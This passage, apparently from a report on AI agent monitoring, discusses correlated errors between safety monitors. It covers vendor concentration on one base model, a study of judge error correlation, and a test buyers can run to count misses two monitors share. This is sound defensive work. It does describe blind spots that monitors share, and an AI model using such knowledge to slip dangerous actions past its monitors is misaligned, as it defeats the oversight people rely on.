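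None of these experiments tested monitors on running AI agents. A monitor is given the company's rules and the user's request, and this context might make two monitors' errors less alike, or more alike if both mistake the same message for permission. Monitors that apply fixed rules, as Pretxt's does, probably share fewer errors with model-based ones, because a ban on deleting customer databases doesn't depend on any model's judgment. A company that wants a second monitor could reasonably start with a rule-based one.

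### Ten vendors with one model

A market can look varied while most of its products depend on the same AI model. If ten vendors each have 10% of sales, the HHI is 1,000, but if all ten rent the same model, an HHI calculated by model is 10,000. An outage at the model's developer would hit all ten vendors at once, and so could a change that made the model worse at recognizing some kind of dangerous action.

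Whether the ten vendors would also miss the same actions depends on how much they add to the model. Two monitors that use different models, with an error correlation of 0.42, are worth about 1.4 independent monitors. Ten monitors that share one model are worth less than those two if their error correlation is above about 0.68. At 0.9, the ten are worth only 1.1 independent monitors.

The evidence is mixed on whether monitors that share a model make more of the same errors. Hossain and colleagues made two judges from each of five small models by asking for a verdict in two different ways. On one dataset, judges built on the same model shared slightly fewer errors than judges built on different models. On another, they shared noticeably more, and the correlation between their errors was 0.19 higher. These models were far less accurate than the ones a vendor would probably rent, so the results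 may not apply to vendors' monitors. Vendors might also add their own rules, training and data, which would make their monitors less alike.

Ten vendors that rent one base model may offer less diversity than two vendors with different models, and they are almost certainly more exposed to a single outage. Buyers and regulators can't see this from market shares, so they would need to know which model each monitor uses, who runs it, and whether the vendor has a replacement ready.

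A buyer can also measure shared misses by testing both monitors on the same set of dangerous actions. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of 400 actions. If their errors are independent, we would expect both to miss the same 4 or so actions, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that number rises to about 22. A test this small can detect that difference, and the buyer can run it before paying for the second monitor.
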